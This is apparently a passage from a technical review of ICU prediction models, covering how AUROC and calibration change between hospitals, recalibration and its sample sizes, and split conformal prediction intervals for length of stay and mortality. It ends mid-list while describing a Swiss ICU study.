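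Missing data may account for some of the loss. Staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale for 99 percent of patients in MIMIC-IV but only 65 percent in eICU, and lactate for 68 percent in MIMIC-IV and 36 percent in eICU. Uddin and colleagues report AUROCs for 115 individual hospitals but calibration only for eICU as a whole. Given the spread Johnson and colleagues found, a pooled calibration-in-the-large of −0.08 is weak evidence that the network predicts the right number of deaths at any one hospital.

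Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*. They studied patients with septic shock who had started on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Six hours after the drugs were started, the models predicted whether the patient's circulation would be stable over the next 18 hours, with adequate blood pressure and no increase in drug treatment. They compared seven algorithms in 3,445 MIMIC-IV patients and then applied the models unchanged to 453 eICU patients.

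The study's main model, again gradient boosting, transferred well to eICU. Its AUROC was 0.720 in MIMIC-IV and 0.730 in eICU, and its calibration slope in eICU was 1.08 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.36). It predicted that 28.3 percent of the eICU patients would stabilize, and 32.7 percent did. That is a modest error, particularly as the two cohorts differed in how the researchers identified sepsis and in which drugs the patients received. But the confidence interval is wide enough that the true slope could be well below 1. The eICU patients also came from 47 hospitals, with a median of three patients each, so the study provides almost no evidence about calibration at a single hospital.

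Other algorithms in the same study did far worse, although they were trained on the same patients with the same inputs. The table shows some of them beside the two models from Uddin and colleagues. The home figures come from held-out MIMIC-IV patients. In the rows from Lu and colleagues, a positive calibration-in-the-large means that more patients stabilized than the model predicted.

| Study and model | AUROC, home | AUROC, eICU | Slope, home | Slope, eICU | Calibration-in-the-large, eICU |
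|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin, event graph | 0.878 | 0.809 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Uddin, gradient boosting | 0.890 | 0.819 | – | 0.84 | −0.40 |
| Lu, gradient boosting | 0.720 | 0.730 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Lu, random forest | 0.718 | 0.685 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Lu, elastic net | 0.718 | 0.696 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Lu, logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.689 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

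Logistic regression's AUROC fell by only 0.03, but its calibration slope fell from 0.89 to 0.23. At that slope, when the model's predicted odds for two patients differed by a factor of ten, their actual odds differed by a factor of about 1.7. Elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the coefficients, did almost as badly.

Models based on decision trees also lost less discrimination than regression in some other studies, but a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration. In the study by Uddin and colleagues, logistic regression fell from an AUROC of 0.870 to 0.729 in eICU, a much bigger loss than that of gradient boosting. Murray, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, trained mortality models on patients in North Carolina and tested them on 12,290 in Oregon. The AUROC of a regression with all 27 of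 their variables fell from 0.86 to 0.55, barely better than chance, whereas that of a random forest fell from 0.83 to 0.80. But the random forest was poorly calibrated in Oregon. Most of the models were poorly calibrated in North Carolina too, so the move can't explain all of the miscalibration.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared MIMIC-IV with a European university hospital and found that logistic regression and other simple models transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns. The type of algorithm alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will transfer. The studies may disagree partly because they differ in what counts as simple. The regression that Uddin and colleagues used had six summary numbers for each vital sign and laboratory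 test, and the one that failed in Oregon used 27 variables and was trained on fewer than a thousand patients.

### Why a stable AUROC can hide the loss

A simple model of the predictions shows how far the AUROC and the calibration slope can vary independently. Suppose that the logits of the predicted risks are normally distributed both among patients who die and among patients who survive, with the same standard deviation σ and means that are δ apart.

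Now draw one patient from each group. The difference between their logits has mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. For the slope, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities. It changes by δ/σ² for each unit of the logit, and by Bayes' rule so do the real log-odds of death. This gives

AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)) and calibration slope = δ / σ²,

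where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a model doubles every logit, both δ and σ double. The AUROC does not change, but the slope halves.

The AUROC doesn't limit how far the calibration slope can be from 1. With an AUROC of 0.80, for example, the slope is 1 only if σ is 1.19. If σ is 1.65, the slope is 0.72, the figure Uddin and colleagues found for their network.

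The formula, applied to the figures from Lu and colleagues, implies that the spread σ of the logistic regression's predictions grew from about 0.9 in MIMIC-IV to 3.0 in eICU. For gradient boosting it stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. The real predictions may not be normally distributed, however, and a few extreme ones could have the same effect as a general widening. Such extremes would fit how the algorithms work. In a regression, doubling an input's distance from the average doubles its effect on the prediction, however unusual the value is, while the decision trees in gradient boosting treat all values beyond their last cutoff alike. An odd drug dose in the eICU records could therefore push the regression's predicted risk close to 0 or 100 percent. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

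A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still rank patients less well than a model trained there. In the four-database experiments by Rockenschaub and colleagues, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, an apparent improvement. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 in that database, because sepsis was easier to predict in those patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend also training a model on the target data, when there are enough patients, to see what AUROC is achievable.

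### How often anyone checks

Most studies of ICU prediction models do not test them on patients from another hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, searched for studies up to December 2023 that used machine learning to predict acute deterioration, such as death or sepsis, within seven days. Of 572 studies, 84 tested their model at a hospital that had not contributed training data. The share rose from 2 of 28 studies published in 2018 to 32 of 134 in 2022.

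The tests also use data from very few places. Of the 84 validated studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data. Much of the evidence on transfer therefore comes from one Boston hospital and one American telehealth service.

On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.027 to 0.052. The true average loss may be larger, since researchers may be more willing to test a model at another hospital if they expect it to perform well there. The review could not estimate the average loss of calibration, because the measures commonly reported were AUROC (in 82 of the 84 studies) and classification measures such as sensitivity and specificity.

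The review cites a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis as an example of how a small loss of AUROC can understate the decline in a model's usefulness. AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organizers also scored the models on timing, giving credit for alerts from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it. On that score, the models did worse at the new hospital than making no predictions.

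The interval from 0.027 to 0.052 is for the average change across many models. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and almost half were losses of more than 0.05. A hospital considering a model needs an interval for the change at that hospital.

### A prediction interval for the next hospital

A random-effects meta-analysis can provide one if the same model has been tested at several hospitals. For each hospital i, the analyst needs an estimate yᵢ of some measure of calibration and its standard error sᵢ. The measure can be the slope, calibration-in-the-large or the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected deaths. The analysis assumes that

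yᵢ = θᵢ + sampling error, with θᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

Here θᵢ is the hospital's true calibration, the value that an unlimited number of patients would give, and τ measures how much true calibration differs between hospitals. The analyst first estimates τ from the spread in the yᵢ that their standard errors can't explain. The estimate of μ is then the average of the yᵢ weighted by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), and its standard error, SE, is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

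The two intervals are

confidence interval for the average: μ ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval for the next hospital: μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k hospitals. The prediction interval is wider because it includes τ. More hospitals make SE smaller, and with enough of them the confidence interval shrinks to almost nothing. They don't make the hospitals more alike, so τ remains.

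The 2018 results from Johnson and colleagues give a rough example. They tested their mortality model at 23 hospitals and found ratios of observed to expected deaths between 0.56 and 1.43, scattered around a value close to 1. This range is 0.94 wide on the log scale. The range of 23 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the log ratios is about 0.24. Part of that is chance. If each hospital had about 70 deaths, the standard error of its log ratio would be roughly 1/√70, or 0.12. Removing this leaves a standard deviation between hospitals, τ, of √(0.24² − 0.12²), or about 0.21.

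The standard error of the average is 0.24/√23, or 0.05. Converted back from logs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average ratio is 0.91 to 1.10, so the model looks well calibrated on average. But the prediction interval for the next hospital is 0.64 to 1.57, which means that hospital could see from 64 to 157 deaths for every 100 the model predicts. Data from thousands of similar hospitals would narrow this interval only to about 0.66 to 1.51. A proper analysis would use each hospital's own ratio and number of deaths instead of the range, and could give a somewhat different answer.

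Such an interval covers the true calibration at the new hospital. If staff there check the model on a few hundred patients, sampling error alone can put their estimate outside the interval.

The most important assumption is that the next hospital comes from the same population as the hospitals in the analysis. In this example, that means American hospitals in one telehealth program in 2014 and 2015, with at least 500 eligible stays. The interval is not guaranteed to hold for a hospital in Amsterdam, a small rural unit, or one of the same hospitals ten years later.

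The normal distribution is also an assumption, and a few hospitals with unusual patients or records can violate it. This matters more for the prediction interval than for the average, because the ends of the interval depend directly on the shape of the distribution. With fewer hospitals, t is larger (3.18 with five hospitals, compared with 2.08 with 23). Five hospitals also give only an imprecise estimate of τ. The estimate can even be zero by chance, which makes the prediction interval hardly wider than the confidence interval, although the hospitals may differ a great deal.

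## Can recalibration at the new hospital repair the predicted risks?

Recalibration keeps the original model and adds a correction estimated from local patients whose outcomes are known. The correction may be a single number. If a correction isn't enough, the hospital can refit the model on its own patients, replacing the old weights. More flexible updates can repair more kinds of error but need more local data.

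### Four ways to update a model

The simplest update adds one number to every prediction on the logit scale:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk).

Here a is the calibration-in-the-large, and adding it makes the average prediction equal the local death rate. Under label shift this correction is exact. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) mention that APACHE III-j, an American severity score, overestimated mortality in Japanese ICUs more than twofold and became more accurate after recalibration on Japanese patients.

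An intercept can't help when the predictions are too extreme. Analysts then estimate a slope as well, a method known as logistic recalibration or Platt scaling:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk).

Suppose b is 0.72, as for the network that Uddin and colleagues moved to eICU, and a is 0. A predicted risk of 5 percent has a logit of −2.94. Multiplying by 0.72 gives −2.12, a risk of about 11 percent. A predicted risk of 80 percent has a logit of 1.39, which becomes 1.00, or about 73 percent. A predicted risk of 50 percent does not change.

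The intercept and slope have to come from the same fit. Most ICU patients have predicted risks below 50 percent, so shrinking the logits without changing the intercept raises the total number of predicted deaths. If the original total was about right, the jointly fitted intercept will be negative. With a slope of 0.72 and a = −0.5, for example, the predicted risk of 5 percent becomes 7 percent and the 80 percent becomes 62 percent. An analyst who combined that slope with a calibration-in-the-large near 0 would predict too many deaths.

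Isotonic regression sorts the local patients by predicted risk and fits a non-decreasing step function to their outcomes. It can follow any calibration curve that never falls, so the correction doesn't have to be a straight line on the logit scale. With few patients, however, the steps largely reflect chance. For example, if none of the 40 local patients with the lowest predictions died, isotonic regression gives every future patient in that range a risk of exactly zero.

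Refitting re-estimates the weight of every predictor. It is the only one of the four updates that can correct a model that gives, for example, too much weight to lactate and too little to age.

Fitting a new model to the new hospital's patients can still give worse predictions than updating an existing one. Elayan and colleagues simulated a target hospital with just enough patients to meet a published minimum for developing a new model, and a source hospital with three times as many. The two differed in their mix of patients, their outcome rate and the effect of one predictor. Updating only the intercept of the source model left a median calibration slope of 0.75. Updating both the intercept and slope brought the median to almost exactly 1, although the calibration slope ranged from 0.74 to 1.29 in 95 percent of runs. A new model fitted only to the target's patients overfitted, with a median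 slope of 0.73 and the lowest AUROC. When the hospitals did not differ, using the source data raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 at the smallest sample size, but by less than 0.01 at four times that size.

### How many local patients it takes

Every correction adds its own sampling error. For an intercept update with n patients and mortality p, the standard error of a is roughly 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), and somewhat larger when patients' risks vary. With 100 patients and 12 percent mortality, the standard error is about 0.31, so the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.6 in either direction. That is enough to turn a correct prediction of 12 percent into anything from 7 to 20 percent. With 100 deaths, which would take about 830 patients at this mortality, the range narrows to between 10 and 14 percent.

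Published guidance mostly concerns the number of patients needed to check a model. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as a starting point and prefer a calculation for each model. Their example model predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43 percent of whom deteriorated. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events to within about 11 percent required 423 patients, but estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 required 949, of whom 408 deteriorated. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) arrives at 1,181 patients in its own example,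 where the calibration slope also needed the largest sample.

Riley and colleagues do not cover updating, but the slope in their calculation is the same b that logistic recalibration uses, so their figures are a reasonable guide. The number of patients needed depends heavily on the outcome rate. With 12 percent mortality, estimating the observed-to-expected ratio with the same relative precision would take about 2,300 patients. A hospital might accept less precision, since a relative error of 11 percent would be only about 1.3 percentage points at that mortality.

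In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested recalibration on simulated patients whose true risks he knew, so he could measure the average gap between predicted and true risks. In one example, he gave a pretrained neural network 500 patients to learn from, with an outcome rate of 10 percent. Logistic recalibration on 100 further patients widened the gap from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. For models developed on 500 patients, intercept and logistic updates with 500 further patients left calibration the same or slightly better. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 further patients. Similarly, in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), Platt scaling improved the calibration of cancer survival models, but isotonic regression on about 360 patients did not.

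Ebrahim's simulated models needed little recalibration because he tested them on the population they came from. He also used real sepsis data with a large shift, where the outcome rate was 4.9 percent in the development data and 19 percent in the new population. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the estimated gap from 12–14 percentage points to about 3, while using 100 patients helped less.

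Even 50 patients can be enough when the original error is very large. *MedJev* (2026) tests a model that makes medical predictions without task-specific training. Platt scaling on 50 labeled patients cut the model's calibration error for in-hospital mortality from 0.286 to about 0.03. A correction based on so few patients is noisy, so it is worth making when predictions are off by 29 percentage points but not when they are off by 1.5. Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients when the population differs, and no recalibration when a large development sample came from the same population.

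Analysts can also use significance tests to choose how to update a model. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a procedure that compares the original model with a full refit and accepts the simplest update that does not fit significantly worse. But in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, this procedure never did better than plain recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well. Passing a test is also weak evidence of good calibration. Ebrahim examined models that had failed a calibration test, been recalibrated and then passed a second test. Only about half of them were adequately calibrated.

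Refitting needs by far the most data. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, calculated that a model with 52 predictors needs 7,300 to 8,800 patients. Even a sample of the recommended size may produce a poor model, because the usual formulas aim for a good calibration slope on average. In Ebrahim's simulations with eight predictors, penalized logistic regression and the two better neural networks had acceptable calibration in only 63 to 83 percent of samples of 3,000 patients at outcome rates of 10 and 30 percent, and in 35 to 50 percent at a rate of 3 percent. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) therefore calculates the sample size that gives an 80 percent chance of an acceptable slope.

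### Why the ranking stays the same

Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, does not change the order of patients by predicted risk, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can give two patients the same predicted risk but cannot reverse their order.

Recalibration therefore doesn't fix a model that ranks patients poorly. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles* applied a model from a Korean surgical database to MIMIC-IV patients with digestive cancers, where its AUROC was 0.676. The study reports that recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.277 to 0.227 without materially improving discrimination. About 45 percent of these patients died within a year, so giving everyone that average risk would have scored 0.247, which is better than the original predictions and slightly worse than the recalibrated ones. With the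 study's intercept of 0.228 and slope of 0.287, a predicted risk of 5 percent becomes 35 percent and one of 90 percent becomes 70 percent. The recalibrated risks are more believable, but they don't differ very much between patients.

Recalibration is also limited because the new risk depends only on the old one, so two patients with the same old prediction always get the same new prediction. It therefore can't be right for both the heart surgery patients and the medical patients in the earlier example, who all had a predicted risk of 10 percent but different true risks.

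Dam and colleagues found errors of this kind in a study of Pacmed Critical, software that predicts whether a patient will return to the ICU or die within seven days of leaving it. Three Dutch hospitals use the software, each with a version trained on its own patients. They wanted to know whether a single model could replace these local versions. They trained gradient boosting models at each hospital, and a pooled model on data from two teaching hospitals, Maasstad and OLVG. They then tested the pooled model at the third hospital, Amsterdam University Medical Center. The study included 44,837 patients.

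At the two hospitals that supplied its training data, the pooled model ranked patients as well as the local ones. It did less well in Amsterdam:

| Patients in Amsterdam | AUROC, local | AUROC, pooled | Observed rate | Predicted, local | Predicted, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.765 | 0.711 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Heart surgery | 0.773 | 0.759 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Other | 0.681 | 0.666 | 9.2% | 8.1% | 9.3% |

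The pooled model's average prediction was almost exactly right for patients who had not had heart surgery, but three times the observed rate for those who had. If Amsterdam updated only the intercept, it would multiply all odds by about 0.71 to bring the average prediction down from 8.1 to 5.9 percent. This would correct the hospital's total, but heart surgery patients would still have an average predicted risk of about 4.9 percent, more than double the observed rate. Predictions for the other patients, who are at higher risk, would become less accurate, with their average falling to about 6.8 percent, well below the observed 9.2 percent.

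The table also suggests why the pooled model ranked patients poorly overall. Its AUROC was only about 0.015 below the local model's within each group, but 0.054 below across all patients. Much of the loss must come from comparisons between the groups, since the model placed many low-risk heart surgery patients too high. Correcting the two groups separately would move these patients down relative to the others, and so could improve the overall ranking, which a single correction cannot do.

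*Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) takes this approach and fits an intercept and slope within each diagnosis group. This requires a lot of data. At a rate of 2.2 percent, Amsterdam would need about 4,500 heart surgery patients to observe 100 readmissions or deaths. Analysts also have to know which groups to separate. Dam and colleagues suggest that the difference came from surgical technique, since OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery, and from local protocols for admission and discharge. A hospital might not think to check its data for either.

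Training a model locally avoids some of these problems when a hospital has enough patients. In an earlier test cited by Dam and colleagues, retraining the same software at a new hospital raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79.

### Tuned to each site, but with different thresholds

Epic also lets hospitals tune the second version of its sepsis model to their own patients. The first version was a fixed regression. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that its pooled AUROC in external validations was 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The second version uses gradient boosting and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

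*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the updated model at four US health systems in 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and ignored scores from after its onset. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model flagged 60 percent of the encounters with sepsis (its sensitivity). The last column shows the share of flagged encounters that had sepsis.

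| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but no single threshold would suit all four. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60 percent but raise more false alarms. Even with thresholds chosen locally, staff in Michigan would have to assess about eight flagged encounters to find one case of sepsis, compared with four in Oregon.

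The thresholds rise in the same order as the share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department, from 39 percent in Michigan to 72 percent at Emory. Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis already present on arrival more easily than sepsis that develops in the hospital. That would give septic patients higher scores at Emory, but four sites are too few to confirm this explanation. The sepsis rate does not explain the differences in threshold, since MetroHealth had the lowest rate and almost the highest threshold.

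Different thresholds do not prove that the model is miscalibrated, because the score that catches 60 percent of cases depends on how sick the septic patients look. It would vary between hospitals even if every score were a correct probability. If the scores were correct probabilities, a hospital could choose a threshold by risk, such as treating everyone above 20 percent, and that threshold would mean the same thing at other hospitals. Epic's scores can't be used this way because they are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues call the model's calibration relatively poor even after local training. Wong and colleagues put their calibration plots in a supplement and give no calibration intercept or slope in the article.

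It is unclear how much the tuning helped, because all four systems had done it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned versions, and its sensitivity was 62 percent at Epic's suggested threshold of 25. This doesn't show that tuning is useless, because the patients and methods differed. The method greatly affects the result, since the AUROC fell to 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues judged predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

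Staff at the four health systems also received alerts based on the scores, which could have affected which patients were recorded as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so some of the cases the model appeared to predict may have been recorded partly because of its alerts. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. A hospital that recalibrates a model already in use faces the same risk, and must repeat the recalibration as its patients and practices change.

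Most of the evidence on this model comes from emergency departments and ordinary wards. Wong and colleagues did not report intensive care separately. Dutta and colleagues did, and found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. In their health system, the score threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 across all encounters, but 18 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

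## What does a conformal prediction interval guarantee?

A hospital that expects a patient to leave in five days also needs to know how far off that prediction could be. Conformal prediction gives an interval for the length of stay, with a width based on the model's errors on patients outside its training data. Its coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the model.

### Setting the width from past errors

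The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the available patients into two groups. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. Train the model on the first group.
2. Apply it to the n patients in the second group, the conformal calibration set, whose outcomes are known. Compute a nonconformity score for each of them. For length of stay, the simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction and y the actual stay.
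3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here 1 − α is the target coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome with a score of at most q. With the absolute error, this gives the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose that a hospital has 19 held-out patients and wants 90 percent coverage. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest error sets the width. The errors, in days, are:

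0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 3.0, 3.6, 4.4, 6.2, 13.5

The 18th error is 6.2 days, so a new patient with a predicted stay of 9 days gets an interval from 2.8 to 15.2 days. One with a predicted stay of 5 days gets 0 to 11.2 days, since a stay can't be negative. The largest error doesn't affect the width, so the intervals would be the same if it were 130 days instead of 13.5.

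With too few held-out patients, the rank is higher than the number of scores. For 8 patients at 90 percent coverage, the rank is (8 + 1) × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only 8 scores. The method then sets q to infinity, so the interval contains every possible length of stay. A finite interval requires at least 9 held-out patients at 90 percent coverage, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

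Intervals based on errors in the training patients would be too narrow, because models usually fit those patients better than new ones. For a similar reason, the hospital should not use the calibration set to choose a model. If it tries two models and keeps the one with the smaller errors on these 19 patients, part of the difference may be luck, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Holding patients back for calibration leaves fewer for training, which can make the model less accurate and the intervals wider. A variant called full conformal prediction uses all the patients for both training and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every candidate outcome of every new patient, which is rarely practical for a large model.

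### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the held-out patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population meet this condition.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the held-out patients, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new patient's true outcome, which is still unknown. Assume no two scores are equal.

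1. By construction, the interval contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.
2. Since q is the kth smallest held-out score, this happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
3. By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
4. Therefore P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

For the 19 patients above, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90 percent. In general it exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), so the intervals aren't much wider than necessary for the score used. Tied scores can only raise the coverage.

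The model's quality doesn't affect coverage because this argument uses the model only to compute the scores. If a model predicted a stay of three days for every patient, its intervals would also have 90 percent coverage, but they would be wider than a better model's because its errors would be larger.

### What the 90 percent averages over

In this proof, both the new patient and the patients in the conformal calibration set are random. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) note in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that the guarantee is an average over both, and over the draw of the training data. If many hospitals each drew their own 19 patients from the same population, set a width and then admitted one new patient, about 90 percent of those new patients would have a stay within their interval.

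A hospital draws its calibration set once, which fixes both the threshold q and the share of future patients whose intervals will contain their actual length of stay. That share might be 94 percent or 84 percent, and the hospital doesn't know which. An unlucky draw affects every later patient until the hospital sets a new threshold.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much this coverage varies. If patients are independent and no scores are tied, it follows a beta distribution:

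coverage after one draw ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

To see why, replace each score by the proportion of all patients in the population who have a lower one. The held-out scores then become n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the kth smallest of them. The distribution has mean m = k/(n + 1), the same figure as in the proof, and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). For a target of 90 percent, this gives:

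| Held-out patients | Rank used | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

The usual guarantee controls only the average coverage across possible calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) suggest about 1,000 held-out cases for most purposes, because coverage will then typically be between 88 and 92 percent.

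A small ICU may have only 100 patients to spare for calibration. If it uses the 95th smallest of their 100 errors instead of the 91st, there is about a 94 percent chance that its coverage will be at least 90 percent, but every patient's interval will be wider.

### Prediction sets for death and other yes-or-no outcomes

The same steps work for a yes-or-no outcome, where the score of a label is 1 minus its predicted probability. You et al. use the same rank k to find the threshold q for their mortality models. If k is higher than the number of held-out patients, every new patient gets both labels.

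A patient with predicted risk p gets both labels if 1 − q ≤ p ≤ q, which requires q ≥ 0.5. The set is empty if q < p < 1 − q, which requires q < 0.5. A single threshold q can therefore produce some two-label sets or some empty sets, but never a mix. In either case, these sets go to the patients with predicted risks closest to 50 percent.

Although every patient will either live or die, the prediction set can be empty when the model is more accurate than the coverage target requires. Suppose a mortality model gives the true outcome a probability above 50 percent for 94 percent of the held-out patients. A 90 percent coverage target allows the method to miss some of these patients, so the threshold falls below 0.5 and patients with risks near 50 percent get an empty set. With a 97 percent target, the threshold rises above 0.5 and those patients get both labels instead. A doctor should interpret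 either result to mean that the model doesn't show which outcome to expect.

Empty sets are a realistic possibility in intensive care, where predicting survival for everybody would already be right for nearly nine patients in ten.

Coverage can also differ between the two outcomes. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a test on 4,900 images from a two-class pneumonia dataset. Split conformal prediction with a 90 percent target covered 90.0 percent of the images overall, but 92.0 percent in the more common class and 84.2 percent in the other.

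### Intervals that are wider for some patients

With the absolute error as the score, every interval has the same width before any part below zero is cut off. In the example with 19 patients, that width is 12.4 days whether the model predicts a stay of 2 days or 20. Long stays are usually harder to predict than short ones, so a single width tends to be too wide for some patients and too narrow for others.

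One remedy is to divide each error by σ(x), an estimate of how much stays vary among similar patients. The interval becomes f(x) ± q × σ(x), which is wider where stays vary more. But it is still symmetric around the prediction, whereas lengths of stay are not. A patient predicted to stay 5 days may stay 25 days longer, but can't leave more than 5 days earlier.

Conformalized quantile regression produces intervals that need not be symmetric around the prediction. It starts with quantile regression, which estimates percentiles of the outcome instead of its average. For a 90 percent interval, the analyst trains the model to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of length of stay for each kind of patient. For the 95th percentile, training penalizes an estimate that is a day too low 19 times as much as one that is a day too high, so the total penalty is smallest when only 5 percent of stays are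 longer than the estimate.

If l(x) and u(x) are the two estimated percentiles, the nonconformity score is

s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

The score is the distance from the stay to the nearer end of the estimated range, with a minus sign if the stay is inside the range. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and the interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

Suppose q is 0.8 days. A patient with estimated percentiles of 1 and 4 days gets an interval from 0.2 to 4.8 days. Another, with percentiles of 3 and 15 days, gets an interval from 2.2 to 15.8 days. If the estimated ranges were too wide, q is negative and all the intervals shrink. The coverage proof still applies, because it works for any score that does not depend on the calibration set.

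Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this method to scaled errors when it is feasible, because an estimated standard deviation may not have a fixed relationship to the percentiles. But q adds or removes the same number of days for every patient, so one value of q can't correct estimated ranges that are too narrow for medical patients and too wide for surgical patients.

### Length of stay in Swiss intensive care units

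A study of 18 Swiss ICUs, each with more than 10,000 admissions, shows how much the choice of method matters. In *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate regression for each unit to predict the logarithm of the length of stay from predictors including severity of illness, nursing workload, age and sex. These kinds of information are available within 24 hours of admission, according to *Probabilistic analysis of COVID-19 patients' individual length of stay*, an earlier Swiss study that also used them.

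Allen and colleagues kept the most recent quarter of the admissions, 77,312 cases, for testing. Of the rest, a random two thirds served to train the regressions and one third to calibrate the intervals. They then built intervals around the same predictions in four ways:

- The Least Squares Prediction Machine, an established conformal method, does not adapt the width of its intervals to the prediction.
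- Conformal binning groups patients with similar predictions and bases the interval on the actual stays of earlier patients in the same group.
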